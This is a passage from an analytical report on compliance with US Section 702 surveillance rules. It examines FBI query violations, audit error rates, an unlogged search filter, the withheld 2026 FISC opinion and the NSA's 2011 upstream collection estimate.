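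Staff had to write down their reason for a search only if they wanted to read the contents it retrieved. The outside advisers had suggested this timing to the FISC in 2018. It answered much of the FBI's complaint about the burden, since a search that retrieved nothing needed no explanation. But it gave less protection than requiring a reason before every search, because an agent who had not yet given one might be able to learn from other information on the results page that an American had been in touch with a surveillance target.

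To deal with uncertainty about nationality, the FBI required staff to mark each search term as a US person's, presumed to be a US person's, or neither. If they chose either of the first two, the system hid any Section 702 content until they entered a justification. They could write their own or pick one from a menu of common situations, such as the person being the subject of an open investigation.

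### What reporting then revealed

The first major opinion after these changes, dated 6 December 2019, described a batch of searches covering about 16,000 people, only seven of whom had an apparent link to anything that could have justified the search. The figure covers a single batch, so it doesn't show how many searches the FBI ran that year or what share of them were improper. The opinion is also poor evidence of whether the new procedures were working, since it came three months after the court approved them. Still, the case showed that the problem of 2017 had continued, because the FBI had used a reason that applied to seven people to search for all the rest.

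By November 2020 the FISC had concluded that the FBI's failure to apply the standard properly was "more pervasive than was previously believed". Better detection is at least as likely an explanation as worse compliance. Reviewers could now pick out the searches that concerned Americans and compare the written reason for each with the standard, so they would have found more violations even if staff behavior had not changed. If overseers treat a rise in reports as proof of worse compliance, they will penalize agencies for improving their records.

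In September 2021 the FISC doubted whether choosing a ready-made justification from a menu amounted to a written statement of facts. "Subject of an investigation" describes a category of person but omits the facts that put this person in it, so a reviewer would still have to ask the user why they chose it. The court also called the FBI's interpretation of the query standard "unreasonably lenient", three years after it had first complained that the bureau and NSD understood the standard differently.

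The same order gives an example of an unreliable count. Since 2018 the law had required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches that looked only for evidence of a crime. The FBI had never asked for one, although the Justice Department had reported several violations of the requirement. The department then told the court that the FBI had run no US-person queries of this kind over three months. The court said this "strains credulity". Because the FBI is mainly a domestic law enforcement agency, it was more likely that staff were not identifying these searches than that they had stopped running them.

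Wrong labels caused a larger gap. DOJ OIG recounts that in 2021 NSD found more than 60,000 queries on which FBI staff had recorded the US-person status incorrectly, many of them in large batches. In over 90% of these, or at least 54,000, staff had marked a US person's identifier as belonging to a non-US person. This is more serious than the opposite mistake because the label controlled the other safeguards. If a user marked a term as "other", no box appeared for a written reason, and the search was left off the list that a reviewer would use to find searches about US persons. A system that relies on users to label their own searches therefore needs someone to check the searches whose labels exempt them from such safeguards.

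The best-known figure comes from the FISC's opinion of 21 April 2022, which disclosed more than 278,000 improper FBI queries. The government first released a redacted version to the public on 19 May 2023, according to ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2021 FISA Section 702 Certification* (2023). Its examples caused an outcry. FBI staff had searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, crime victims, and over 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who searched for the donors said that the campaign was a target of foreign influence. NSD concluded that only eight of the identifiers had close enough ties to foreign influence to meet the standard, almost the same proportion as in the batch of 16,000.

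Press accounts often described the total inaccurately. McBrien (2023), writing for Lawfare, called it the number of times the FBI had improperly used its "702 database". Fox News' *FBI improperly used warrantless search powers 278,000 times* treated it as searches for US citizens in the year ending November 2021. The opinion's figure counts queries that did not meet the standard for searching raw FISA information, which includes what the government collected under traditional orders against individual targets as well as under Section 702. The figure is not limited to Americans, and it is not a rate for one year, because the incidents behind it go back to at least 2020.

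The total counts queries, not people or decisions. Each term in a batch is a separate query, so the search for campaign donors accounts for about 19,000 of the total, although it may have been one analyst's idea. An agent who looks up one woman by her name, phone number and email address has run three queries. The total therefore can't be used to work out how many Americans the FBI wrongly searched for or how many of its employees broke the rules.

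The total is also a minimum, because NSD was still checking only some of the FBI's searches. EFF, a digital rights group, complained that neither the court nor the public knew how many improper searches the FBI had run in a given period, and that the government often added to its first account of an incident as it found more problems. It also objected to the almost 13-month delay before publication. By then Congress was already debating whether to renew Section 702, and the FBI had changed the systems that had allowed many of these searches.

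### Changing the search tools

The written reasons introduced in 2019 mostly made it easier to find improper searches afterwards. In 2021 and 2022 the FBI concentrated on making such searches harder to run, under pressure from the FISC and the Justice Department's leadership.

Some violations resulted from a default setting. When a user searched several databases at once, the system included raw Section 702 information unless the user opted out. The FBI had chosen this default to reduce the risk that staff would miss a warning of an attack, but it meant that an agent looking for an ordinary case file could easily search intercepted messages without knowing it. The FBI reversed the default in DIVS in June 2021 and in its main system for FISA information in August. Users then had to opt in to search Section 702 material, and the FBI developed a reminder for those who left it out, in case they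 had meant to include it.

This change prevents inadvertent searches. It doesn't stop deliberate ones, but it makes them easier to recognize, because someone who has actively selected Section 702 information can't plausibly claim to have searched it by mistake.

The opt-in requirement probably had the greatest effect on the number of searches. ODNI's annual statistics put the FBI's US-person queries at up to 3.4 million in the year to November 2021 and about 204,000 in the following year. Part of the fall has another cause, because about 1.9 million of the earlier queries came from a few large batches of identifiers for potential victims of foreign hackers. Excluding those, the number still fell by about 86%. A large majority of the FBI's searches of this material seem to have happened because of a default setting.

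In June 2021 the FBI also began to require a bureau lawyer's approval before anyone used the batch tool to run 100 or more queries, so that a single mistake would not produce thousands of violations. A lawyer who saw a list of 19,000 campaign donors could ask how each was connected to a foreign government before the search was run. The FBI's lawyers had given roughly that kind of advice in March 2017, and staff had ignored it. Under the new rule, running a large batch without approval was a clear breach that a reviewer could identify without judging the merits of the search. But batches of fewer than 100 queries still needed no approval, and a lawyer who misunderstood the standard could still approve an improper search.

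That autumn the FBI stopped accepting ready-made justifications. Before users could see the results of a US-person query, they had to explain in their own words which specific facts made it likely to retrieve foreign intelligence. The requirement is aimed at people who haven't noticed that they lack a good reason. Someone who begins to type "he was arrested at a protest" may realize that the sentence does not mention a foreign power. The requirement is less effective against an employee who is prepared to lie, although reviewers can compare a false statement with the case file.

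Other measures dealt with misunderstanding of the law. In November 2021 NSD, ODNI and the FBI issued joint guidance with examples of proper and improper searches, a belated response to the court's complaint that they didn't share an understanding of the standard. From 2022 staff had to complete training every year to keep their access. In March 2022 the FBI also began requiring the deputy director and a senior bureau lawyer to approve searches involving especially sensitive subjects, such as public officials and political candidates. This safeguard also depends on the user, who has to recognize that a name belongs to a candidate before seeking approval.

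NSD and the FISC both found that compliance improved after these changes but remained imperfect, and Congress wrote several of them into law in 2024. The FBI introduced most of the changes within about nine months, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. The changes may also have deterred some necessary searches. Several FBI and NSD employees told DOJ OIG they were very concerned that the number of searches kept falling, because staff might not be running some that they should. Reviewers cannot use the log to find searches that agents were too nervous to run.

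The log could also miss searches. The FBI's main search system included a filter for a target's contacts, which the bureau eventually switched off. DOJ OIG found that the filter generated queries that the FBI did not track, so a reviewer who audited every US-person query in the log would not have seen them.

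## Checking for violations that audits miss

In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), which requires the Justice Department to review every search that the FBI identifies as a US-person query. Reviewers had previously relied on samples. Audits since then have found that about 1% of these searches broke the rules, a much lower rate than before 2022. But a search enters the full audit only if the FBI's system recorded it as a query and the user labeled it correctly. For more than ten years the FBI had a filter whose searches it did not record as queries, and in March 2026 the FISC reportedly objected to similar tools.

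### What the 2024 law requires

Before RISAA, FBI staff needed permission only for batch queries and sensitive queries. Now a supervisor or an FBI lawyer must approve every US-person query in advance, except in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety. The deputy director must approve queries about political figures and journalists, and an FBI lawyer must approve batch queries of any size and queries about religious figures. Political appointees may not take part in approving batch queries or the most sensitive queries.

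Before running a search, the user must also write down the specific facts that make the search likely to find foreign intelligence. The FBI adopted this rule in September 2023, and RISAA later wrote it into law. RISAA also bans searches that look only for evidence of a crime, with exceptions for threats to life and for the government's duties in litigation, such as giving evidence to a defendant.

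Two teams then check each US-person query, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The board, a federal watchdog, did not vote on this staff report because it lacked a quorum. Seven auditors in the FBI's Inspection Division review the queries every week. NSD's lawyers also review them weekly, although the law allows them 180 days. The lawyers look at the search term, the date, the user's name and the written reason.

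The FBI's other queries get less attention because both teams still check only samples of them. NSD usually visits 20 to 30 field offices, and before 2023 it reached some of the smaller ones only once every four years. DOJ OIG thought that it could be wasteful for two teams to review every US-person query, and that the FBI's auditors could review more if they duplicated less of NSD's work. The auditors had few people to spare because their office consistently had more than a dozen vacancies. The office's head resigned in April 2025, a month after staff learned that the office would become part of the Inspection Division and that the head's post would disappear.

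RISAA's full audit also applies only to the FBI. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used 7,724 US-person query terms in 2025, slightly more than the FBI's 7,413. The two totals are not strictly comparable, partly because the NSA's share leaves out searches of metadata, but the audit clearly does not cover a large part of the searches for Americans.

### What the error rates measure

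The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's March 2025 opinion collects figures from four opinions spanning about two years. The figures come from different groups of searches, so the apparent trend may not be real.

| Source | Share that failed | Searches counted |
|---|---|---|
| FISC, April 2023 | About 1.8% failed the query standard | FBI queries that NSD reviewed |
| FISC, April 2024 | About 4.2% failed the query standard | FBI queries that NSD reviewed |
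| FISC, September 2024 | About 1.1% failed the query standard | FBI queries that NSD reviewed |
| FISC, March 2025 | 0.9% failed the query standard (171 of 19,364) | Queries that included Section 702 data, from reviews of 17 FBI field divisions between August 2023 and October 2024 |
| FISC, March 2025 | 0.66% failed the query standard (31 of 4,732) | Queries that users marked as US-person or presumed US-person, audited under RISAA and reported by 14 March 2025 |
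| Privacy board staff, citing DOJ OIG | 0.7% failed the query standard; 1.34% broke that or another rule | All queries the FBI identified as US-person queries, April 2024 to April 2025 |

The first four rates depend heavily on which offices NSD visited. Between December 2023 and May 2024, reviewers found that 5.29% of FBI queries broke the rules, mostly because one analyst had misunderstood them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board notes that the rate would have been 1.61% without that analyst's mistakes. The rise to 4.2% in the April 2024 opinion and the fall to 1.1% five months later are therefore weak evidence that compliance changed.

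The 0.9% rate is also weak evidence about RISAA, because more than two thirds of the searches it covers came from reviews of the months before the law or the weeks around its passage. About 0.7% of searches failed in those reviews, compared with about 1.3% in the later ones. The increase doesn't show that compliance got worse overall, because it came from a single field division that had 46 failures in 396 searches. Without that division, the later rate would have been about 0.6%.

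The way reviewers count batch jobs can make the FBI's record look worse. If an analyst searches for 50 phone numbers from a terrorist's phone and two don't meet the standard, all 50 count as violations. Different counting methods probably also explain why official figures sometimes conflict. Between September and November 2024, the FBI ran 348 searches solely for evidence of a crime, according to the court's opinion, but the privacy board's staff counted 114 for the whole year to November.

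The RISAA audits are a better measure because they don't depend on which offices are chosen. The full-year figure of 1.34% includes searches that met the legal standard but broke some other rule, such as searches run without the required approval.

DOJ OIG concluded in October 2025 that the FBI no longer appeared to be running improper searches for Americans on the scale of a few years earlier. It found that the bureau had made all the changes to its searches that RISAA required, and that most of the remaining violations were administrative mistakes such as typing errors. It also cautioned that one year of data could not show whether the improvement would last. The inspectors interviewed 26 people at the bureau and the Justice Department but took their compliance figures from NSD's reports, so their review did not independently test whether those reports left anything out.

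### Searches that left no record

The filter, which let users pick one of a target's contacts and read that person's messages, had been part of the FBI's main system for FISA information since 2014. Its drop-down version also showed how many times each contact appeared in the results.

Suppose an agent searched for the email address of a foreign target in 2023. The system did not require a written reason because this was not a US-person query. The filter then listed 40 people who had written to the target, including a woman in Ohio who appeared 12 times. When the agent clicked on her name, the system displayed her 12 messages. If the agent had typed her address into the ordinary search box, the system would have required a label for the term and a reason before showing her messages. From April 2024, a supervisor or lawyer would also have had to approve the search, and NSD would have audited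 it, but using the filter triggered none of these steps.

NSD noticed the problem while reviewing a field office in August 2024. It eventually classed these selections as queries because each one ran a new search with the selected person's account as the search term. However, it lacked the data to judge whether past selections had complied with the rules. The system had not been set up to record each use, so nobody can say how many there were.

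The published error rates could not reflect any of these searches. An error rate is the number of failed searches divided by the number reviewed, and a search that the system never logged as a query is missing from both. Suppose staff had used the filter 1,000 times to read Americans' messages during the period covered by the RISAA audits, and 200 of those uses were improper. The true failure rate would have been 231 out of 5,732, or about 4%, but the published rate would still have been 0.66%.

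NSD believed that most uses of the filter, though not necessarily all, would have met the legal standard if the original search had. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff considered the risk to privacy minimal, since the filter almost always showed messages that the first search had already retrieved. They were partly right, since the agent in the example could have found the woman's messages by scrolling. But every query retrieves part of a collection that the FBI already holds lawfully, and Congress still restricted US-person queries because picking out one American's messages is itself an intrusion. An agent with a good reason to read a foreign target's email may not have a good reason to read everything a particular American wrote to that target.

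NSD's investigation found no sign that staff had used the filter for improper searches about sensitive subjects or solely for evidence of a crime. This is weak reassurance, since most of the records that could have shown such searches did not exist. The FBI later rebuilt the filter so that the system logs each use as a query and shows the usual prompts. The Justice Department found that the new version complied with the rules, and the FBI switched it back on in 2025.

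The full audit also misses undermarks, the reviewers' term for US persons' search terms that users recorded as non-US persons'. The wrong label exempts these searches from approval too. Unlike use of the old filter, an undermarked search leaves a log entry, so NSD may find it when sampling a field office's searches, but many others could go unnoticed.

Labels have been less reliable than the searches themselves. In the reviews that the FISC discussed in April 2023, about 5.7% of queries were mislabeled. The rate was about 2.3% in April 2024 and 7.5% that September. The September figure came from a smaller sample, and one field office made a disproportionate number of the mistakes. The government's report for December 2024 listed 2,275 US-person queries, 56 US-person queries that weren't labeled as such, and 261 other queries wrongly labeled as US-person, 113 of which were deliberate entries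 for system updates and testing. The court said that the FBI still needed to keep more accurate records.

More than half of the 56 undermarks concerned searches for material that prosecutors might have to disclose to defendants, which RISAA allows, so the undermarks don't look like a scheme to avoid scrutiny. But 56 is a minimum, because it includes only the mistakes that somebody found. If even a small share of the FBI's searches about supposed foreigners concerned Americans, the number of US-person queries that missed the full audit could be large compared with 2,275.

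Some staff may be avoiding queries altogether. The Justice Department told the privacy board's staff of anecdotal evidence that FBI personnel were looking through Section 702 material by hand instead. The querying rules don't apply to this, so the user needs no approval or written reason, and an audit of queries won't detect it. Reading by hand could also be more intrusive than a search, because an agent looking for one American's emails might read several other people's in the process.

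### Evasion or too much caution

Many critics believe the government has misused its powers and is hiding the evidence. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accused the Trump administration of misusing Section 702 and then breaking the law to conceal it. On this view, the low error rates are evidence only that staff follow the rules in the areas auditors check.

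The history of the FBI's filter shows a serious failure of attention, but it doesn't support a charge of deliberate evasion. The filter predates the 2018 law that first defined a query and required agencies to record US-person terms, and the Justice Department's own lawyers found the problem and reported it to the court. But although the FBI changed its search systems several times after 2018 to satisfy the court, nobody seems to have asked until 2024 whether the new rules covered a tool that staff were already using. Auditors who start from the list of recorded queries are unlikely to notice such a tool, so NSD needed to examine what the software did when a user clicked on a name.

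The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff take a much more favorable view of compliance and worry that the FBI now searches too little. The FBI used 119,383 distinct US-person search terms in 2022, 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024. Justice Department officials suggested that the drop is partly due to the process, which requires users to fill in a long form, write a justification and obtain approval. They also suggested that some users are tired of constant audits and others fear discipline for an honest mistake. An agent who doesn't run a search might miss a link between a foreign terrorist and somebody in the United States.

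Some FBI and NSD employees share this concern, and it is plausible because auditors can fault agents for running improper searches but not for failing to run proper ones. But the evidence so far is mainly opinions and anecdotes, and neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has systematically studied the decline. Someone could check a random sample of national security cases for facts that would have justified a search nobody ran.

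The latest figures also suggest that staff are not becoming steadily more reluctant to search. The number of US-person terms rose by about a third in 2025. Searches involving politicians, journalists, religious figures and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 to 839, and searches in batch jobs rose from 673 to 3,486. The bureau said that staff had become more familiar with the rules and that operational needs had grown, but it had not formally studied either increase. Part of the growth in batch searches came from looking for evidence that the government might have to disclose in criminal cases, so that growth is weak evidence of whether agents are searching enough for foreign threats.

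Critics and the board's staff could both be right. Long forms and frequent audits might discourage careful agents from using the search box while leaving other routes to the same messages open. The published rates can't rule this out, because they cover only searches made through the official process.

### The unpublished opinion of March 2026

A more recent FISC opinion might show how widespread such routes are, but the public can't read it. The court issued the opinion on 17 March 2026 and approved another year of surveillance. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote that the Justice Department later delivered a classified copy to Congress. Their letter appears in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Wyden's Senate office.

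Accounts of the opinion's contents come from a senator and the press. Senator Ron Wyden serves on the committee and has long campaigned for stricter limits on surveillance. In an open letter to other senators on 3 June, he wrote that the opinion "describes serious abuses of Section 702" affecting the rights of Americans (Wyden, 2026). The details were in a separate classified letter, so outsiders can't judge whether "abuses" means deliberate misuse or unlawful searches that staff ran in good faith.

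In *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, Baratta (2026) reported that the judge had found serious problems with intelligence agencies' filtering tools. In *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling*, VPNLab.io (2026) summarized a more specific account from WIRED, which said the filters let analysts pull Americans' messages out of intercepted data without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires.

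If this is accurate, the court found much the same fault in 2026 that NSD had found in the FBI's filter a year earlier. That would be harder to excuse as an oversight, because the Justice Department had known since February 2025 that selecting a name in a filter could count as a query. But the reports don't establish how many searches the filters ran, how many of those would have met the legal standard, or whether the court was describing new tools or past use of the FBI's old one. The judge still renewed the program, which the law permits only if the procedures satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

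The privacy board's staff published their favorable assessment on 2 April, 16 days after the ruling. But its compliance rates for US-person queries end in April 2025, so they can't confirm or refute whatever the court found about later searches.

The dispute over publication began while Congress was deciding whether to renew Section 702. At the end of April, Wyden wanted a 45-day extension of the law to require the government to declassify the opinion, but Tom Cotton, the committee's Republican chairman, objected. The Intercept (2026) reported that Wyden instead secured a promise from Cotton and Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, to send a letter asking the executive branch to release it within 15 days. The letter could not compel a release, and the 15 May deadline passed without one. Before the deadline, Sean Vitka of the campaign group Demand Progress had told The American Prospect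 (2026) that a refusal would prove the government was keeping information from Congress ahead of an important vote.

Members of Congress could read the classified version, so Vitka's charge applies more clearly to the public. Most voters, journalists and outside experts had no way to check what members said about the ruling or to press them on it. The opinion was still secret when Section 702 lapsed in June.

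The law also requires the government to declassify and publish significant FISC opinions within 180 days, which in this case meant by 13 September 2026. The government had authorized the release of the March 2025 opinion after 178 days, with many passages blacked out. The need to protect secret methods could justify similar redactions in the 2026 opinion, but doesn't easily explain why the government has withheld all of it. Senators Wyden and Adam Schiff asked the Director of National Intelligence and the Attorney General to explain the delay by 6 November and name the officials responsible.

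EPIC, a privacy group, requested the opinion on 7 October under the Freedom of Information Act. ODNI agreed on 15 October to handle the request quickly but did not answer EPIC's emails of 30 October and 16 November, according to the complaint described in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026). On 24 November, EPIC sued in federal court in Washington to force the release of the opinion, which the government should already have published.

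Requests for other Section 702 records have also moved slowly. In April 2026, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, accused the FBI of deliberately delaying the release of such records just before a scheduled vote on renewal. Cato had made a similar complaint two years earlier. At an earlier stage of its lawsuit, Justice Department officials acknowledged that they had set relevant records aside for review in October 2023 and never reviewed them, blaming a staff shortage. According to Cato's account at the time, the judge had not yet ruled on its request for an injunction when the House prepared to vote on RISAA in April 2024. Such lawsuits can make incident reports public, but they can't recover a record of each name that FBI staff selected in the old filter, because the system was not designed to keep one.

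## Establishing how far a violation reaches: the 2011 upstream collection case

In 2011 the NSA told the FISC that for years it had been collecting Americans' messages in a way the court had never approved. The agency didn't know how many it had collected, a gap much like the one the FBI's old filter left. This time, though, the messages were still in the agency's databases, so the NSA examined a sample of them and the court used the results to estimate the total.

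### How upstream collection picked up unrelated messages

In 2011 the NSA collected internet communications under Section 702 in two ways. It got most of them from internet companies, which handed over individual messages from their own systems. It intercepted the rest as they crossed the internet's backbone, the main links that carry data between networks. This second method, called upstream collection, supplied about 9% of the more than 250 million internet communications that the NSA acquired under Section 702 each year, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of 3 October 2011. The court accepted that upstream collection produced valuable intelligence that the NSA could not get any other way.

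The upstream devices scanned for a target's selector, such as an email address, anywhere in the traffic, so they picked up messages to and from the target and "about" communications, in which other people mentioned the selector. The court knew this much and had approved certain categories of "about" communications since 2008.

The court did not know that the NSA's devices acquired whole "transactions", which are sets of data packets that a computer receives and reads together. A transaction may contain one message or many. Suppose a man in Denver opened his webmail and the provider sent 30 emails to his computer in one transfer. If one of them mentioned a target's email address, and the transfer crossed a link that the NSA was monitoring, the NSA acquired all 30, including his emails to his doctor and his landlord.

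The NSA used technical filters to exclude wholly domestic communications, those whose sender and recipients were all in the United States. But a message usually travels in several stages, and the data sent at each stage has to identify only the computers at the two ends of that stage. An email from Denver to Boston that passed through a foreign server could therefore look like foreign traffic for part of its journey.

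### From a "clarification" to an estimate

The government filed its yearly applications for approval on 20 and 22 April 2011. On 2 May it sent the court a letter under Rule 13(a), which covers misstatements in earlier filings. The title called the letter a "clarification" of upstream collection, which understated the problem. The NSA had been acquiring whole transactions since before the court first approved Section 702 surveillance in 2008, and every approval since then had assumed that it acquired individual messages.

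Judge John Bates sent the government written questions on 9 May. In its reply on 1 June, the government maintained that the NSA had never found a wholly domestic communication in its upstream collection. The court sent more questions in June. On 8 July, Bates told senior Justice Department officials that he still had serious concerns and might be unable to approve this part of the program. The NSA submitted the results of its sample on 16 August, 15 weeks after the letter. The court held a hearing on 7 September and received the last filings on 13 September.

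The law gave the court 30 days to rule on the applications but allowed it to extend that period. The court did so three times, twice at the government's request, and ruled on 3 October. The NSA kept collecting throughout these five months because its existing authority continued while the court considered the new applications.

NSA staff manually examined a sample of 50,440 transactions from the roughly 13.25 million that the agency had acquired upstream between 1 January and 30 June 2011. They found 5,081 bundles, 10 of which contained at least one wholly domestic message.

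They had not checked the other transactions, about 90% of the sample, for domestic messages. As soon as they saw that a transaction carried a single message, they had moved on to the next. When the court raised this, the NSA looked further but did not provide an estimate. It said only that a single message was no more likely to be domestic than a bundle was to contain a domestic message. The court used that statement to make its own calculation:

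1. Ninety percent of 13.25 million is 11,925,000 single messages in six months.
2. Ten bundles out of 5,081 is 0.197%.
3. If the same percentage of single messages were domestic, the NSA acquired about 23,000 of them in six months, or 46,000 a year.
4. The NSA separately estimated that it had acquired between 996 and 4,965 bundles with a domestic message in six months, or about 2,000 to 10,000 a year.

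Adding the 46,000 single messages to the upper estimate of 10,000 bundles gives 56,000 a year. The opinion refers only to "tens of thousands" of wholly domestic communications and doesn't give this sum. The sum mixes two units, because a bundle counts once even if it contains 20 domestic messages.

The figure of 56,000 is not a true maximum either, because the calculation treats 0.197% as exact although it rests on only ten bundles. The same method would give about 18,000 domestic single messages a year at the bottom of the NSA's own range for bundles and roughly 90,000 at the top. The real number could be lower still if single messages were less likely to be domestic, as the NSA believed. The sample was good enough to show that the problem involved thousands of messages, but not to give a precise total.

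Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall wanted similar figures at the same time. *The Reclassification of Details on the 2011 Upstream Fight* (2017), a post on the national security blog emptywheel, recounts that they asked how many Americans the collection affected and that James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, declined to provide real numbers. The post argues that the NSA's follow-up on single messages in September, within 48 hours, shows how fast it can produce rough estimates when it has to. That follow-up is weak evidence, because it contained no estimate. The full sample is better evidence, because the NSA produced it within four months for a judge who could refuse approval, a power the senators lacked.

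### What the sample could not establish

NSA staff stopped analyzing a message once they found that one party to it was abroad, so the sample provided no count of Americans' international messages, which the law also protects. The court had to infer their number from the "active user" of each bundle, the person whose account was sending or receiving it.

| Active user | Estimated bundles a year | What the court inferred |
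|---|---|---|
| The target, abroad | 300,000 to 400,000 | All the messages were to or from the target, so these raised the least concern |
| Someone else, in the United States | 7,000 to 8,000 | Most of the messages were probably with other people in the United States |
| Someone else, abroad | At least 1.3 million | Most of the messages were probably between foreigners, but if even 1% of the bundles held one protected message, that would add more than 10,000 |
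| Unknown | 97,000 to 140,000 | These probably added substantially to the number of protected messages |

From these figures the court concluded that, besides the domestic messages, the NSA was probably acquiring tens of thousands of messages a year from people who were protected by the Fourth Amendment and had little or no connection to a target. This conclusion is less certain than the estimate of domestic messages because it depends on assumptions about whom people write to. The second row of the table is based on 17 bundles.

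The unknown row was also a problem for the domestic estimate. In 224 of the 5,081 bundles, the NSA could not work out who the active user was or where, even after reading every message. It asked the court to presume that none of them contained a domestic message. Bates accepted that the number was probably small but refused to treat it as zero. There were 22 times as many undetermined bundles as confirmed domestic ones, so even a low rate among them would have changed the estimate noticeably. If 5% of them had contained a domestic message, the total would have risen from ten to 21.

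The sample also covered only six months of a practice that was several years old. It couldn't be used to predict later collection either, because internet companies keep changing how their services transmit data. It measured what the NSA had acquired, not how many of those messages analysts had read.

### Why the program survived

Section 702 requires targeting procedures reasonably designed to prevent the NSA from intentionally acquiring a message when it knows, at the time of acquisition, that the sender and all recipients are in the United States. The government argued that it acquired domestic messages unintentionally, because its filters had failed. Bates rejected this argument because the equipment was working as designed and, after the sample, the NSA knew that it would keep acquiring such messages.

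The government still won on this point because Bates read the statute's knowledge requirement as applying to each message separately, at the time of collection. The NSA knew that roughly one transaction in 500 contained a domestic message, but its devices could not tell which, so it never knew that a particular message was domestic when it acquired it. Bates wrote that the NSA had "circumvented the spirit" of the law but considered the wording clear. His reading gives an agency more legal freedom if its equipment can't recognize domestic messages. He told the NSA to keep improving its ability to collect only the messages it sought.

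Bates accepted the minimization procedures' rules on acquiring and sharing information, but found that the rules on keeping it did not meet the statute. Under the government's proposal, an analyst who opened a bundle had to check only the messages they wanted to use. If the analyst noticed a domestic message, the NSA would delete the whole bundle. Otherwise, the bundle would go back into the database for at least five years, with no marking to warn the next reader. Thousands of domestic messages would have stayed there, along with thousands of others to, from or concerning Americans. The government conceded at the hearing that marking the bundles would be better, but it had not looked into whether that was feasible.

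Bates also held that the targeting and minimization procedures, taken together, violated the Fourth Amendment as applied to these bundles. He accepted a foreign intelligence exception to the warrant requirement, but the surveillance still had to be reasonable. The government stressed how few of the 26.5 million transactions a year contained protected messages. Even 56,000 would be only about 0.2% of them. Bates replied that the absolute number mattered too, and that tens of thousands was "a very large number".

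Bates objected mainly to collecting messages that had no connection to a target, which the NSA had acquired only because they were bundled with one it wanted. Most of the 56,000 messages in the case's best-known figure were instead single domestic messages that mentioned a target's selector. Bates found the collection of these troubling, but thought they were reasonably likely to contain foreign intelligence and so did not raise the same constitutional concerns.

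The order was correspondingly narrow. The government had 30 days to correct the faults or stop acquiring bundles except when it knew that the active user was the target. The rest of the program, including telephone surveillance and everything internet companies handed over, continued as before.

### The new rules and the purge

The government submitted amended procedures on 31 October. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of 30 November 2011 describes the main changes:

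- The NSA had to separate out bundles whose active user was in the United States or in an unknown location. Only specially trained analysts could open these, and they could release a bundle to other analysts only after checking that it contained no domestic messages.
- Released bundles carried a permanent marking. Before using any message from a bundle, an analyst had to check where the sender and recipients were and record the result.
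- If a message was to or from an American and had no connection to a target, analysts could use it only to protect against an immediate threat to life.
- The NSA had to delete upstream data after two years instead of five.

The amended procedures also barred analysts from searching upstream data for known Americans. This mattered because Bates had just approved lifting the ban on such searches in the rest of the NSA's Section 702 data.

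Bates approved the new procedures. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court noted that the procedures would depend largely on how analysts were trained, and that their records would give auditors something to check.

The older data remained a problem because the NSA could not separate out the risky bundles in it, and a criminal statute forbids anyone to use or disclose information that they know, or have reason to know, came from unauthorized electronic surveillance. Bates asked the government in October 2011 how this statute applied, and the government replied in November that it did not.

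In April 2012 the government told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that the NSA had made a "corporate decision" to delete all the upstream data it could identify from before 31 October 2011. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2012) reported in September that the deletion was complete, as far as was reasonably feasible. Some of the data may have survived in databases that no longer showed where it came from. The NSA also identified intelligence reports that drew on the old data. Where it could not confirm that a report was based entirely on properly collected messages, it told recipients not to use the report without its permission.

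Bates never had to rule on the government's argument about the criminal statute. emptywheel's *NSA Reported a Section 702 Upstream Overcollection Incident in 2012* (2015) attributes the deletion to his interpretation of the same statute in 2010, when he held that the court had no power to permit conduct that Congress had clearly prohibited. That explanation is plausible, because the NSA had good reason to expect to lose the argument again. The deletion protected the people whose messages the NSA should not have had, but nobody can now sample the earlier years, so the 2011 estimate will probably remain the only one.

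### Two earlier misrepresentations

In a footnote to the October 2011 opinion, Bates wrote that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed "a substantial misrepresentation" about the scope of a major collection program. The first two disclosures concerned programs that collected metadata rather than the contents of messages.

From May 2006 the NSA collected Americans' telephone records in bulk, under orders that allowed it to search them only for numbers that met a standard of reasonable suspicion. But every day it compared new records with an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its analysts. On 15 January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, or about 11%, had met the standard (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2009). The U.S. government acknowledged in its *Memorandum of US* (2009), filed that February, that the NSA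 had described the alert list to the court inaccurately.

Judge Reggie Walton concluded in March 2009 that the NSA had violated the search requirement so often that this part of the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". He let the collection continue but restricted access to the records, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re production of tangible things from [redacted information]*, an entry in a University of Michigan database of court cases. On 30 April the NSA told the Justice Department about further violations by analysts searching and storing the records, according to the Clearinghouse's entry on a later order.

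The second program, which the court had approved in 2004, collected metadata about internet communications. After learning of the alert list, Walton ordered the government to check this program too, because it worked in a similar way. emptywheel's *Working Thread Internet Dragnet Dump 3 Early 2009 Documents* (2014) reconstructs the government's reply from declassified files. The government admitted to only one practice that violated the court's orders, although there were several. The NSA discovered a much larger violation only after completing a full review of the program in August 2009. Since the program began, the agency had been collecting kinds of data that the court had not authorized, and virtually every record contained some. The program ended in 2011, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT*.

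These cases help explain why Bates did not accept the "clarification" letter as a full account. When the government reported a problem with one program, Walton had asked about another, and the first answer he got was incomplete. The larger violation emerged only when the NSA examined the system from end to end.

### The search limits fail

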